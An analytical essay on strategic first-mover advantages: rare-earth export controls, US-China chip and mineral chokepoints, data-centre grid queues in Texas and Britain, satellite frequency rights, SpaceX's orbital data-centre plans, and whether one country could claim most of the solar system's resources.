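In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim. Japan detained the captain, and China stopped rare-earth exports to Japan for two months without announcing it. Tatsuya Terazawa, then in charge of economic policy at Japan's trade ministry, told Davis and Notoya that he knew nothing about rare earths until a colleague warned him that the whole car industry might have to stop. China had also cut its export quotas for every country, and prices outside China rose several-fold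 over the next year, then fell most of the way back by 2013.

Terazawa put together a package worth just over $1 billion, which critics thought excessive. In 2011 Japan's minerals agency, Jogmec, and the trading company Sojitz provided $250 million in loans and equity to Lynas, an Australian mining company that was short of money. In return, Japan got a long-term supply of rare earths. Lynas mined its ore in Australia and refined it in Malaysia, where local opposition and legal challenges delayed the refinery for months. Sojitz received its first large shipments in 2012. The lenders had to restructure the loan in 2016, according to Quartz, and their joint venture put more money into Lynas in 2022 and 2023.

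Japan's total demand for rare earths also fell to 30% below its 2010 level, as manufacturers learned to concentrate dysprosium at the surface of a magnet, where it has the most effect. Solís and Tagami, in *What lessons can be learned from Japan's critical minerals strategy*, report that China's share of Japanese rare-earth imports dropped from 85% in 2009 to 58% in 2020. Davis and Notoya give industry estimates of 90% or more in 2010 and 60% to 70% in 2025. On either count, more than a decade of subsidy reduced the dependence by about a third.

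The legal response was slow as well. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization about China's export quotas, which China defended as a way to conserve resources and protect the environment. The organization ruled against China in 2014, and China dropped the quotas in 2015. By then cheap supply had returned. The company that owned Mountain Pass had spent heavily on restarting the mine while prices were high. It went bankrupt in 2015 and the mine closed again, until MP Materials took it over in 2017.

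The World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023) said Japan's effort had arguably protected it from another embargo, despite further quarrels with China. But in January 2026 China tightened its controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses. Japan was most exposed in the heat-resistant elements, which Sojitz had only begun to buy from Lynas in October 2025. By March Japan had secured 75% of Lynas's output of heavy rare earths, the group that includes dysprosium and terbium, according to Caixin Global (2026). Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell 82% in the first half of the year, according to a headline in *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026), though the figure suits Beijing and the publisher, the *Global Times*, is a Chinese state newspaper.

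### The controls of 2025

In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, to any country. Shipments fell sharply in April and May, and carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere ran short of magnets. Some slowed or stopped production. Ford had to close the Chicago plant that makes its Explorer, according to Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*, a Romanian summary of a BBC report.

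Beijing granted licences over the following months and exports recovered, but the IEA reports that dysprosium and terbium still cost about five times as much in Europe as in China in spring 2026.

In October 2025 China added five more elements and some refining equipment and technology to its list. It also announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to trade parts made abroad that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology. The United States had long applied a similar rule to semiconductors. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month, and in November China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April licence requirements in force.

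On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to lapse, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On 24 November it also extended to 27 January its suspension of a separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers use these materials, and China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had not dismantled its system of controls and still prohibited exports to the American military.

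The United States also had complaints. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed China to fully carry out its 2025 commitments, and a former senior official said in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) that some people in the government believed China had delivered less than it promised.

### Why copies don't get built in time

A Ford plant closed within weeks of China's April export controls. Trump has said that the United States could secure ample rare earths in about a year, but Japan still depended on China for more than half of its imports after ten years of seeking other suppliers. A country planning for the 2030s can therefore copy China's refineries, but not soon enough to help a manufacturer that runs out of magnets this month.

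Cheap Chinese supply discourages companies from building refineries before exports are cut off, even though building early would make sense. Suppose a Chinese refinery can produce a kilogram of oxide for $50, and a newcomer's costs are 50% higher, at $75. China restricts exports, the price rises to $150, and the newcomer starts building. Four years later, exports have resumed and the price is $60. The newcomer now loses $15 on every kilogram, not counting the cost of the plant. Much the same happened to Mountain Pass's former owner. Tagami adds that existing suppliers could increase output to push prices down and make a new project fail. Investors who expect this will stay away, so the suppliers may never need to do it.

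Governments can take on this risk. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium-praseodymium. According to Johnston, the oxide's market price averaged $55 in 2024 and $69 in 2025, so the guarantee was about 60% above the 2025 average. Tagami proposes going further for the scarcer heavy elements, with several governments promising to buy a refinery's entire output.

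The IEA estimates that meeting demand for magnet rare earths outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. That is small compared with the $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China that the October controls would put at risk if China enforced them fully. The $6.5 trillion is the value of the goods that depend on the magnets, not a forecast of losses. Tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car.

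Each company would prefer that others pay to support a new refinery. A carmaker that buys more expensive magnets from the refinery bears the extra cost every year, while a competitor that buys cheaply from China still benefits if the refinery makes an embargo less likely.

Stockpiles are a cheaper precaution. The IEA estimates that holding a year's worth of vulnerable magnet rare-earth imports for all countries outside China would cost about $200 million net. Such a stockpile would have kept Ford's plant open in 2025, but Japan needed much longer than a year to find other suppliers.

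### Chokepoints on both sides

China also depends on the United States and its allies, which control the best AI chips and the machines that print them. Chinese companies cannot replace either soon. If either government cuts off the other, it can expect retaliation it has no quick way to withstand. In 2025 China's export controls helped pressure Washington into backing down in the trade war, according to *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026).

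A similar test came in November 2026, when the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry said this violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. Eight days after the American announcement, it nevertheless extended the suspension of its minerals ban. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls and hold off on reimposing its own on rare earths, because doing so would wreck the truce.

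The United States and China still take smaller measures against each other despite their mutual dependence. In June 2026 the United States added companies to its list of Chinese military firms, and China responded by restricting exports to ten American companies. They included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two of the firms trying to build an alternative to Chinese supply. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* called the move largely symbolic for magnet exports but expected it to raise costs and cause delays for American rare-earth projects, which could make China's position harder to copy.

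The two kinds of cut-off also take effect at different speeds. Carmakers use up magnets with every car, so a shortage can stop a factory in weeks. Installed chips keep working, so an embargo on new ones hurts mainly over the following years, as competitors pull ahead. China can therefore do more damage quickly, which would give it the advantage in a crisis decided within months, while the United States can do more to hold back China's AI companies over several years.

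Restraint could also end if politicians no longer want it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised Xi. The Pentagon plans to bar more Chinese minerals from American weapons starting on 1 January 2027. Arms makers have asked for exemptions because approving other suppliers may take up to two years, according to UA.News' *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons*.

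Each side is also trying to escape its dependence. If the United States and its allies had enough refineries and magnet plants while China still lacked advanced lithography machines, Washington could tighten its chip controls with less fear of retaliation. If China got its own machines first, it could withhold magnets more freely. A government that expected to lose its advantage might use it early, while it still worked. Both countries will probably remain vulnerable for most of the next decade. The IEA projects that China will still refine 70% of magnet rare earths in 2035, and Chinese chips made with domestic EUV machines may not reach the market until the mid-2030s or later.

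## Land and grid connections for data centres

AI owners need somewhere to run their chips, but bare land is a small part of the expense. In Taylor County, West Texas, home to the Stargate data centres that serve OpenAI, the median asking price is $10,825 an acre, more than twice the average for rural Texas (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*). Even at that price, a thousand acres would cost about $11 million. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, puts the average cost of a data centre at £9.5 million per megawatt (MW) of capacity (Mondaq, *Ofgem’s Proposed Data Centre Connection Reforms*). A large data centre of 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW), would therefore cost about £9.5 billion.

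Developers compete for land with permits and a large supply of electricity that will be available soon. Fuel alone isn't enough. Gas prices at the main trading hub in West Texas were below zero on 118 of the first 131 trading days of 2026 because the pipelines out of the region were full.

### How a place in the queue becomes valuable

Before a grid operator connects a large new customer, it has to check that the lines can carry the extra power. Suppose a district's lines have room for another 1,000 MW, and three developers ask for 600 MW each. The developer who applied first gets 600 MW. The next gets 400 MW and waits for new lines to supply the rest, and the last waits for all 600 MW. Their sites may be equally good, and their AIs may have recommended the same plan, but the operator allocates power in the order they applied. If the first developer gives up, the operator has to redo its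 calculations for the other two.

For years developers could join the queue for a grid connection cheaply, so they asked for far more power than they expected to use. The National Law Review's *The New Race for Power* compares a place in the British queue to a free call option, a right to buy something later at a price fixed now. Between May 2024 and August 2025, British projects with at least 9 GW of requests switched from battery storage to data centres, for which their places in the queue were worth more.

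The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, used to study large customers one at a time. Inside Climate News' *As Data Centers Jostle to Get on Texas’ Grid* reports that ERCOT had designed this process for 40 to 50 projects, then received 225 new requests in a year. In June 2026 ERCOT adopted Batch Zero, a process in which it studies many projects together and divides the available capacity among them. Projects that had already passed certain studies keep their allocated capacity (ERCOT, 2026), but later ones may get all they asked for, part of it, or nothing until a future batch.

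Galaxy Digital builds data centres for other companies to rent. In January 2026, before a cut-off date of 4 March, ERCOT approved 830 MW at Galaxy's Helios campus, and it has provisionally exempted that capacity from further rationing. Galaxy has requested another 1,000 MW at the same campus, which must compete with everyone else's requests. The land and the owner are the same, so Galaxy's advantage on the 830 MW comes from the earlier approval.

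### The queues in Texas and Great Britain

The Texas totals below come from *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026), and the figure for connected customers comes from Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. For Britain, the amounts that data centres have requested and connected come from *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), and the longest wait comes from techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*.

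| | Texas (ERCOT) | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Total requests | 474 GW (August 2026) | 125 GW (June 2025) |
| Data centres' part of that | about 90% | about 73 GW |
| Peak demand on the whole grid | 91 GW | 45 GW |
| Already connected | 5.9 GW of large customers | about 2 GW of data centres |
| Wait | no date for the Batch Zero results | up to 8 years |

Developers will not build most of the projects that have requested grid connections in Texas. In April 2026, 321 GW of the requests had no supporting studies. When the grid operator ERCOT provisionally sorted projects in September, it protected 66.4 GW, put 127.9 GW into a group that will share the remaining capacity, and excluded 302.2 GW, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Even the protected projects would use almost three quarters as much power as Texas's record peak demand.

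On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection. ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped letting data centres of 75 MW or more switch on. To stay in Batch Zero, projects must show that they are ready to build, for example with a deed or lease and permits (KERA News, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026). The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion, or up to about $300,000 for each delayed megawatt (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026).

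In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. The state began issuing them again on 16 November, and the first reportedly went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The grid pause still appeared to be in force at the end of November. ERCOT planned to finish its audit by 10 December, and the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a moratorium on data centres once she took office, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

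### Rent on the best sites

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained why landowners can grow richer without doing anything. Farmers use the best land first. As people need more food, farmers also turn to worse land, where a sack of grain costs more to grow. All grain sells for the same price, which has to cover costs on the worst land in use, so a farmer on better land has money left over. The landlord can charge up to that amount, which Ricardo called rent, because another farmer would be willing to pay it.

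The same reasoning applies to data centres. Suppose each one spends $60 million a year on chips, AI models, buildings and staff. Electricity costs $10 million a year at a few good sites and $40 million at the worst sites that operators need to use. Customers must then pay $100 million a year for a data centre's output, or nobody would use the worst sites. An operator on a good site spends only $70 million, so the site's owner can charge the remaining $30 million as rent.

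| | Chips, models, buildings and staff | Electricity at the worst site in use | Price of the output | Rent on a good site | Rent as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $60m | $40m | $100m | $30m | 30% |
| Chips and models get cheap | $10m | $40m | $50m | $30m | 60% |
| Demand grows, so operators use worse sites | $10m | $60m | $70m | $50m | 71% |

When chips and models become cheap and available to everyone, competition passes the savings on to customers. The rent on good sites stays the same, so it becomes a larger share of what customers pay. If cheaper computing raises demand so much that operators turn to even worse sites, the rent rises too. An AI owner who bought a good site early keeps this rent, while one who leases has to share it with the landlord when the lease comes up for renewal.

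Landlords in Abilene, the county's main city, have also been able to charge more since construction workers arrived, without making their houses more useful. Kern reports that the average rent has risen by nearly 50% in a year, to almost $2,600 a month.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz extended this idea to advanced AI in 2019. If machines can replace workers and people can keep making more machines, land and other things that people can't make more of become scarce, and their owners can collect much of the gain. Because a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, governments could tax these gains and share them out without discouraging production.

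Ricardo's argument depends on a fixed supply of good sites, but for data centres that supply is fixed only for a while. The economist Alfred Marshall later used the term quasi-rent for income from something that is scarce only until people build more of it. In the example, if operators could generate their own electricity anywhere for $15 million a year, the rent on a good site would drop to $5 million. British farm rents fell in the late nineteenth century after railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain. New power lines, or eventually data centres in orbit, could similarly lower the rents on today's best sites.

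Chips and models are also far from cheap and equal. While chips are in short supply, chipmakers can take much of the income that would otherwise go to site owners. The price site owners can charge also depends on what alternatives late entrants have.

### Generating power on site

Marty and Warin use the term "quasi-essential" for a facility that competitors can do without, but only at a serious disadvantage. They apply it to data and cloud infrastructure, but it also suits a grid connection, since a data centre can generate its own power. The oil company Chevron has a 20-year agreement to supply Microsoft with 2.67 GW from a gas plant near Pecos, Texas. The plant will have no grid connection, so the governor's pause doesn't affect it. Chevron expects to deliver power in 2028, though as of late November it had not made its final investment decision.

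Companies have announced about 38 GW of on-site gas generation in Texas, by one bank's count, but several of the largest projects have no customers yet. In Britain, developers have made about 117 applications and enquiries about supplying data centres from the gas network, many of them as a stopgap until the sites can connect to the grid. In Tennessee, xAI ran its Colossus cluster partly on portable gas turbines while it waited for more grid power.

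Data centres that generate power on site may also have to wait for equipment. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, ended 2025 with about 80 GW on order or reserved, roughly four years of production at its planned rate of about 20 GW a year. Large transformers, which a site needs to change the voltage of its supply, took an average of 128 weeks to arrive in mid-2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Chevron had reserved turbines from GE Vernova by early 2025, and a competitor who copied its plan a year later would have found fewer delivery slots left.

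A developer that builds a power plant on site may still have to queue for a grid connection. The power company NRG plans a 1.2 GW gas plant alongside a Texas data centre. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, has provisionally classed the project among those that must share the remaining capacity, according to BIC Magazine's *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process*.

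### Restarted reactors and second-hand sites

Most closed nuclear plants cannot be restarted, so the usable ones are scarcer than gas turbines. By late 2025 American companies were working to restart three. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor can produce 835 MW, and its owner, Constellation, expected to spend $1.6 billion to reopen it. Google made a 25-year deal in 2025 for most of the power from Duane Arnold in Iowa, a plant of about 615 MW. Rural electricity cooperatives had contracted for the output of the third, Palisades in Michigan, which produces about 800 MW.

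A late competitor is unlikely to find a fourth plant like these, but this hardly matters because the three together would produce less power than Chevron's gas plant for Microsoft. A company that also wants low carbon emissions has fewer substitutes, though.

Entrants can also buy a site from someone with a less profitable use for it. Bitcoin miners need plenty of electricity, and many connected to the grid before the AI boom. Galaxy bought Helios, then a bitcoin mine with about 180 MW, for $65 million in 2022. It now has approval for more than 1.6 GW there, although it does not expect to switch on the 830 MW approved in January until 2028. Anyone buying a similar mine today would probably have to pay for its potential to expand. But many companies with sites and places in grid queues are developers who want tenants, so a late AI owner has more sellers to choose from than B had in the hundred-site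 example.

An entrant can also go somewhere with a shorter queue. About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's area and may be exempt from the pause, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Companies can build abroad too. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW data centre in Abu Dhabi, and planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. An owner that builds abroad depends on the host government, and on the US government for licences to export the chips.

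### Rules that take back unused places

Governments can also weaken an early applicant's hold on its place in the grid queue. In July 2026 *Curate* (2026), a consultation paper from the regulator Ofgem, proposed a fee for data centres in the British queue, along with milestones they would have to meet to stay in it. Developers would pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accepted a connection offer, get the money back when the site switched on, and lose it if they left the queue early. A 100 MW project would pay between £24 million and £71 million, and most projects already in the queue would have to pay too.

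This would make it expensive to hold a place without intending to build. It would also allocate places by who can afford to wait instead of who applied first, which would help a rich latecomer more than a small one. A large AI company could easily leave £71 million with the regulator for several years, but a start-up might not be able to.

Most large projects in Texas had to provide $50,000 of security per megawatt by 24 July to enter Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*. Under a draft rule, a project that withdrew would get back only 20% of the security left after paying the utility's costs. A draft contract would also let ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, reallocate a customer's capacity in some circumstances.

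Britain's experience suggests that such rules can speed up connections, but unevenly. Ofgem says its wider reforms have brought forward 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years. A clear-out mainly affecting power stations and batteries cut the main queue from more than 700 GW to 283 GW. Yet 210 of the 340 projects that had been promised protection had their connection dates or locations changed, according to *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026).

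The Batch Zero rules in Texas let data centres connect earlier if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain, and Ofgem is setting up a taskforce to develop a similar arrangement for Britain. An owner whose AI can postpone some of its work could accept those terms more easily than one whose customers are waiting for answers.

A moratorium has the opposite effect from a fee on unused places because it keeps newcomers out. Unless it also covers existing data centres, their owners can keep running them while nobody else can set up nearby. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that New York already has a statewide moratorium. If Hinojosa introduces one in Texas, the sites already connected there are likely to become more valuable, even if she intends it to restrain the industry.

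## Orbits and the resources of space

A data centre in orbit would run on sunlight and need no land or grid connection, so its owner could avoid the queues on Earth. But low orbits also have a queue, for radio frequencies. Satellites send and receive data by radio, and two that use the same frequency over the same place can interfere with each other. Governments settle who may use which frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency.

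### Filing for frequencies

Companies cannot file with the ITU themselves. A government does it for them, usually through its telecoms regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). For a constellation, meaning a group of satellites that work together, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The government sends the ITU a description of the planned orbits and frequencies. The date on which the ITU receives it sets the constellation's priority.
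2. Governments that file later have to negotiate with earlier filers whose signals their satellites might disturb. The ITU calls this coordination.
3. The operator has seven years from the filing date to put one satellite into one of the orbits it described, according to an FCC paper.
4. The operator then has to launch 10% of the constellation within two more years, half within five and all of it within seven.

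Governments added step 4 in 2019, for certain frequency bands. ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems* explains that they wanted to stop operators from holding frequencies without using them. Until then, an operator could keep its claim for thousands of satellites by launching one. SpaceNews reported that an operator that misses a deadline now keeps rights only in proportion to the satellites it has launched.

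Suppose a government files for 10,000 satellites in January 2027. The operator needs one in orbit by January 2034, 1,000 by 2036, 5,000 by 2039 and the rest by 2041. If it has launched only 2,000 by then, it keeps its priority for those, and later filers no longer have to work around the other 8,000.

An early filing can hold a place for fourteen years, which is a long time, particularly if AI is changing every few months. Latecomers can still use the same frequencies if they avoid interfering with the earlier system, for example by switching off a beam whenever two satellites line up, though this reduces their capacity somewhat.

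### Starlink and its followers

SpaceX runs Starlink, by far the largest constellation, which sells internet access. The table gives the position in October and early November 2026.

| Constellation | Owner | Satellites in orbit | Permitted or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | SpaceX | about 7,300, counting only the V2 model | 15,000 permitted, 100,000 requested |
| Amazon Leo | Amazon | 396 | 3,232 by July 2029 |
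| GuoWang | Chinese state | 222 | 12,992 |
| Qianfan | a Shanghai company | about 200 | 1,296 by 2027 |

Starlink's numbers come from Neenan (2026), *Amazon Leo Aiming to Sway Consumers From Starlink With Prime, Other Bundles*. The 7,300 excludes Starlink's older satellites and 26 of the newer V3 model that were still moving to their final orbits. Qianfan's numbers come from a Russian news report, Life.ru's *Китай вывел на орбиту ещё 18 спутников интернет-системы Qianfan* (2026), and are the least certain because the total adds November's launch to a count from June and misses any changes in between.

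Amazon is building satellites faster than it can launch them. According to The Vanguard USA's *Amazon Leo passes 1,000 satellites built, plans 2026 service* (2026), Amazon's factory has built more than 1,000 satellites and can make 27 a week, but hundreds of them are waiting in Florida. Two of the rockets Amazon relies on were out of service in October. It has launched about 28 satellites at a time, so it needs roughly 100 more launches by July 2029, or three a month. Its first 14 launches took about a year and a half.

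China's state constellation, GuoWang, is behind schedule. China planned to launch 310 GuoWang satellites in 2026 and had launched 86 by 10 October, according to Mediasat's *China launches 27th batch of GuoWang internet satellites* (2026). It plans to launch 900 in 2027 and 3,600 a year from 2028. Each rocket has so far carried about eight, and at that rate 3,600 satellites would take about 440 launches a year. China had made 71 launches of all kinds in 2026 by 10 October, so it will need much larger rockets.

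The deadlines meant to take unused claims away from early filers have so far helped the leader, SpaceX. Amazon's American licence required it to have 1,616 satellites in orbit by 30 July 2026, and SpaceX opposed giving it more time. In June the FCC waived the deadline but removed Amazon's priority until March 2028, according to *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026). Entrevue's *Satellite Internet* reports that satellites Amazon launches after the July date must not interfere with Starlink's signals, and that Amazon could regain priority as early as October 2027 if it shows that it has the satellites and the rockets.

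A company that files late can sometimes buy frequency rights instead. In 2026 the FCC approved a $17 billion transaction that lets SpaceX use frequencies for mobile phones, provided it builds the network on schedule. But those rights are valid only in the United States, and a company needs a permit for each country where it sells its service.

### A million data centres

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centres. The FCC normally answers such a request by opening a processing round, in which competitors can apply for the same frequencies and the agency considers all the applications together. SpaceX asked it to skip that step, arguing that its record of quick launches made the benefits foreseeable rather than speculative.

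The FCC approved SpaceX's Starmind constellation on 25 November 2026. The satellites will be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX has to put the first in orbit by November 2033 and complete the constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). It told investors that it expects to start as early as 2028 (CBS News, *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*).

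To launch a million satellites in 14 years, SpaceX would have to put up about 71,000 a year, nearly five times the total number Starlink is permitted to have in orbit. Amazon called the plan a lofty ambition and asked the FCC to refuse it, as did the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that the objections included the risks of collisions and of failed satellites falling to Earth. SpaceX has promised to test each satellite at a low altitude before raising it.

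If SpaceX launched all one million satellites and spread them evenly through the permitted altitudes, each would have a cube of space about 70 kilometres across, which a satellite crosses in nine seconds. There would still be room for a second million from another owner. But close approaches rise roughly with the square of the number of satellites, so they would become about four times as frequent, and both owners would have to keep steering to avoid collisions. The first owner would therefore have a period with fewer close approaches and, perhaps, some say over who must move.

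The approval binds only companies that need an American licence, and it doesn't confer ownership of those altitudes. China can authorise its own satellites there. Lawyers have also questioned how far the FCC's power over radio extends to data centres in space, according to National Law Review's *Bringing Order to Orbit* (2026). According to *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing*, a blog post by the software firm SoftwareSeni, the start-up Starcloud plans 88,000 satellites, and Blue Origin, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has proposed 51,600.

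### Who owns the rockets

Demand for these orbits depends on the price of launches. The same blog post describes a planned Starcloud satellite that weighs 3 tonnes and supplies 200 kilowatts, or 15 kilograms for each kilowatt. If launches cost $2,000 a kilogram and the satellite lasts five years, launching it costs $6,000 a year for each kilowatt. On Earth, a kilowatt running all year costs about $530 at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. Orbit would match that only if launches fell to about $175 a kilogram, even before counting the solar panels and the radiators that get rid of the heat. A company facing an eight-year wait for a grid connection might pay more.

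SpaceX hopes to lower launch prices with Starship, a very large reusable rocket that was still in testing in October 2026. SpaceX already launches nearly 80% of all payload sent into space, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). If Starship cost SpaceX $100 a kilogram to fly and it charged other companies $300, SpaceX would pay $300 a year for each kilowatt in its own data centres, while the other companies would pay $900 in theirs. Only SpaceX's cost would be below the price of power on Earth. Starcloud's chief executive has said that his company can make little progress until Starship flies.

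Blue Origin is about two years older than SpaceX, so SpaceX did not get this position by being first. Blue Origin's largest rocket exploded on the launch pad in May 2026. *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says newcomers struggle partly because they must pay for years of development before they earn anything. It adds that China has shown it is willing to spend that much. RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* judged it "unlikely, but not impossible" that China would overtake the United States in annual launches.

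Competitors can in principle copy reusable rockets, since engineers know that they work and several firms are building them. It is unclear how much the leader can do before its competitors' rockets are flying. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, discussed this in a podcast with its researcher Tom Davidson and a former colleague, Avi Parrack. According to the summary in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), they discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is in service, and whether it could then "pull up the ladder" and keep others out of space.

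### Davidson's argument about the solar system

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) had already described what such a lead might be worth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If technology made it possible to use all of the sun's energy, output could rise about a billionfold, assuming raw materials did not run out first. A country that controlled most of that energy would dominate the world economically, and it could gain that control by claiming resources nobody yet owns, without attacking anyone.

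In the more modest of the argument's two versions, each country takes a share of space in proportion to its economy. Suppose one country produces 90% of the world's output because it has far better technology. Technology is non-rival, so the others eventually copy it, and they catch up once there is little left to invent. But if the leader has meanwhile taken 90% of the solar system, it still has 90% of the energy when everyone has the same technology. Its claim on space makes a temporary lead permanent, but it must first reach 90% some other way, such as through the accelerating growth that Davidson discusses in the same essay.

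In a more ambitious scenario, a country would become dominant by claiming resources in space. Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources, and leaves the answer open. Other countries might foresee this and refuse to allow it. But the leader might convince them that it would respect their sovereignty, or might get more than a proportional share of the resources by being first.

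A simple model shows how that could happen. Suppose a leader has 60 units of space industry and everyone else together has 40. Each side uses its industry to build more, and its total doubles every year until nothing is left to claim. If both start on the same day, they finish with 60% and 40% of the resources. If the leader starts a year early, it has 120 units when the others begin with 40.

| Leader's head start | Leader's industry when the others start with 40 | Leader's final share |
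|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60% |
| 1 doubling | 120 | 75% |
| 2 doublings | 240 | 86% |
| 3 doublings | 480 | 92% |
| 6 doublings | 3,840 | 99% |

Three doublings therefore turn 60% into more than 90%. That takes three years if industry doubles annually, three months if it doubles monthly, and thirty years if it doubles once a decade.

Latecomers might not feel behind. Growing a billionfold takes about 30 doublings, and after the first 20 the two sides together would be using only about a thousandth of what is available, with the rest unclaimed. The final shares would already be set by then, unless somebody changed the pace or the rules.

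Followers could catch up by growing faster than the leader. The model assumes that both sides grow equally fast, but followers can copy designs that the leader had to work out by trial and error. If the followers' industry doubled every 11 months and the leader's every 12, the followers would make up most of a three-year head start over 30 years. A human-centred owner who starts early could lose its lead to a growth maximiser in the same way.

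### Factories that build factories

Nobody has built an industry that reproduces itself in space. Davidson guesses that, on Earth, physical capital would double in about a year once AI could do all the work that people do, and he later came to think faster growth was more plausible than he had at first. Both are guesses about machines that do not exist, and an industry on the Moon or an asteroid would have no nearby suppliers for the things it could not make itself.

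An industry in space would probably learn to make computer chips late, because the machines that print them depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. Suppose a lunar factory could make 99% of its own weight in new equipment and had to import the remaining 1%. Each tonne from Earth would become 100 tonnes on the Moon, but the factory could grow only as fast as the deliveries arrived. Whoever controlled the rockets would control everyone else's growth until somebody learned to make the last 1% on the Moon. Parrack and Davidson count having to launch less mass from Earth among the first-mover advantages in space, along with scarce orbital slots, better robots and more chances to learn from failure.

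### The Outer Space Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature in 1967, and more than 100 countries have since joined, including China. It forbids any country to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, using or occupying them, or any other means. On its face, the treaty rules out the land grab Davidson describes.

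The Outer Space Treaty does not say who owns material that somebody has dug up, and the United States passed a law in 2015 that lets American companies keep and sell what they extract. A country that reads the treaty as allowing this could not annex an asteroid, but its companies could take all of the asteroid's material. The treaty also does not limit how much sunlight one country's satellites may collect.

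The Outer Space Treaty may even help whoever arrives first. Countries must pay due regard to each other's activities and consult before doing anything that could cause harmful interference. If one country has built a mine on the best patch of lunar ice, nobody else can lawfully put another mine on top of it, even though the first country doesn't own the ground. The ITU's rules have much the same effect on frequencies, but they set deadlines and cut an operator's claim back to the satellites it has launched if it misses them. The treaty has no equivalent rule.

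The treaty also has no court or police of its own, and a country can leave on a year's notice. It would be most useful early on, when several countries can still retaliate against one that breaks it. If one country already had most of the solar system's industry, the others would be relying on its goodwill.

### Attacking and defending an early lead

Other countries could resist the leader's claims. The Forethought podcast lists jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites as ways to do so. A country with little or nothing in orbit could use any of these, and some cost little compared with what they would destroy. Satellites are vulnerable because they follow predictable paths and have little armour. An early base on the Moon would need supplies from a few launch sites on Earth, which an enemy could hit without going to space.

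Debris makes the contest over orbits worse than the one over power sites. If a follower blows up satellites at a crowded altitude, the fragments endanger everyone's satellites, but the leader has more of them to lose. As in Wei Dai's button game, the side that cares less about the damage can gain something by threatening it. The leader's satellites may then protect it only as long as its competitors also have something worth keeping in orbit.

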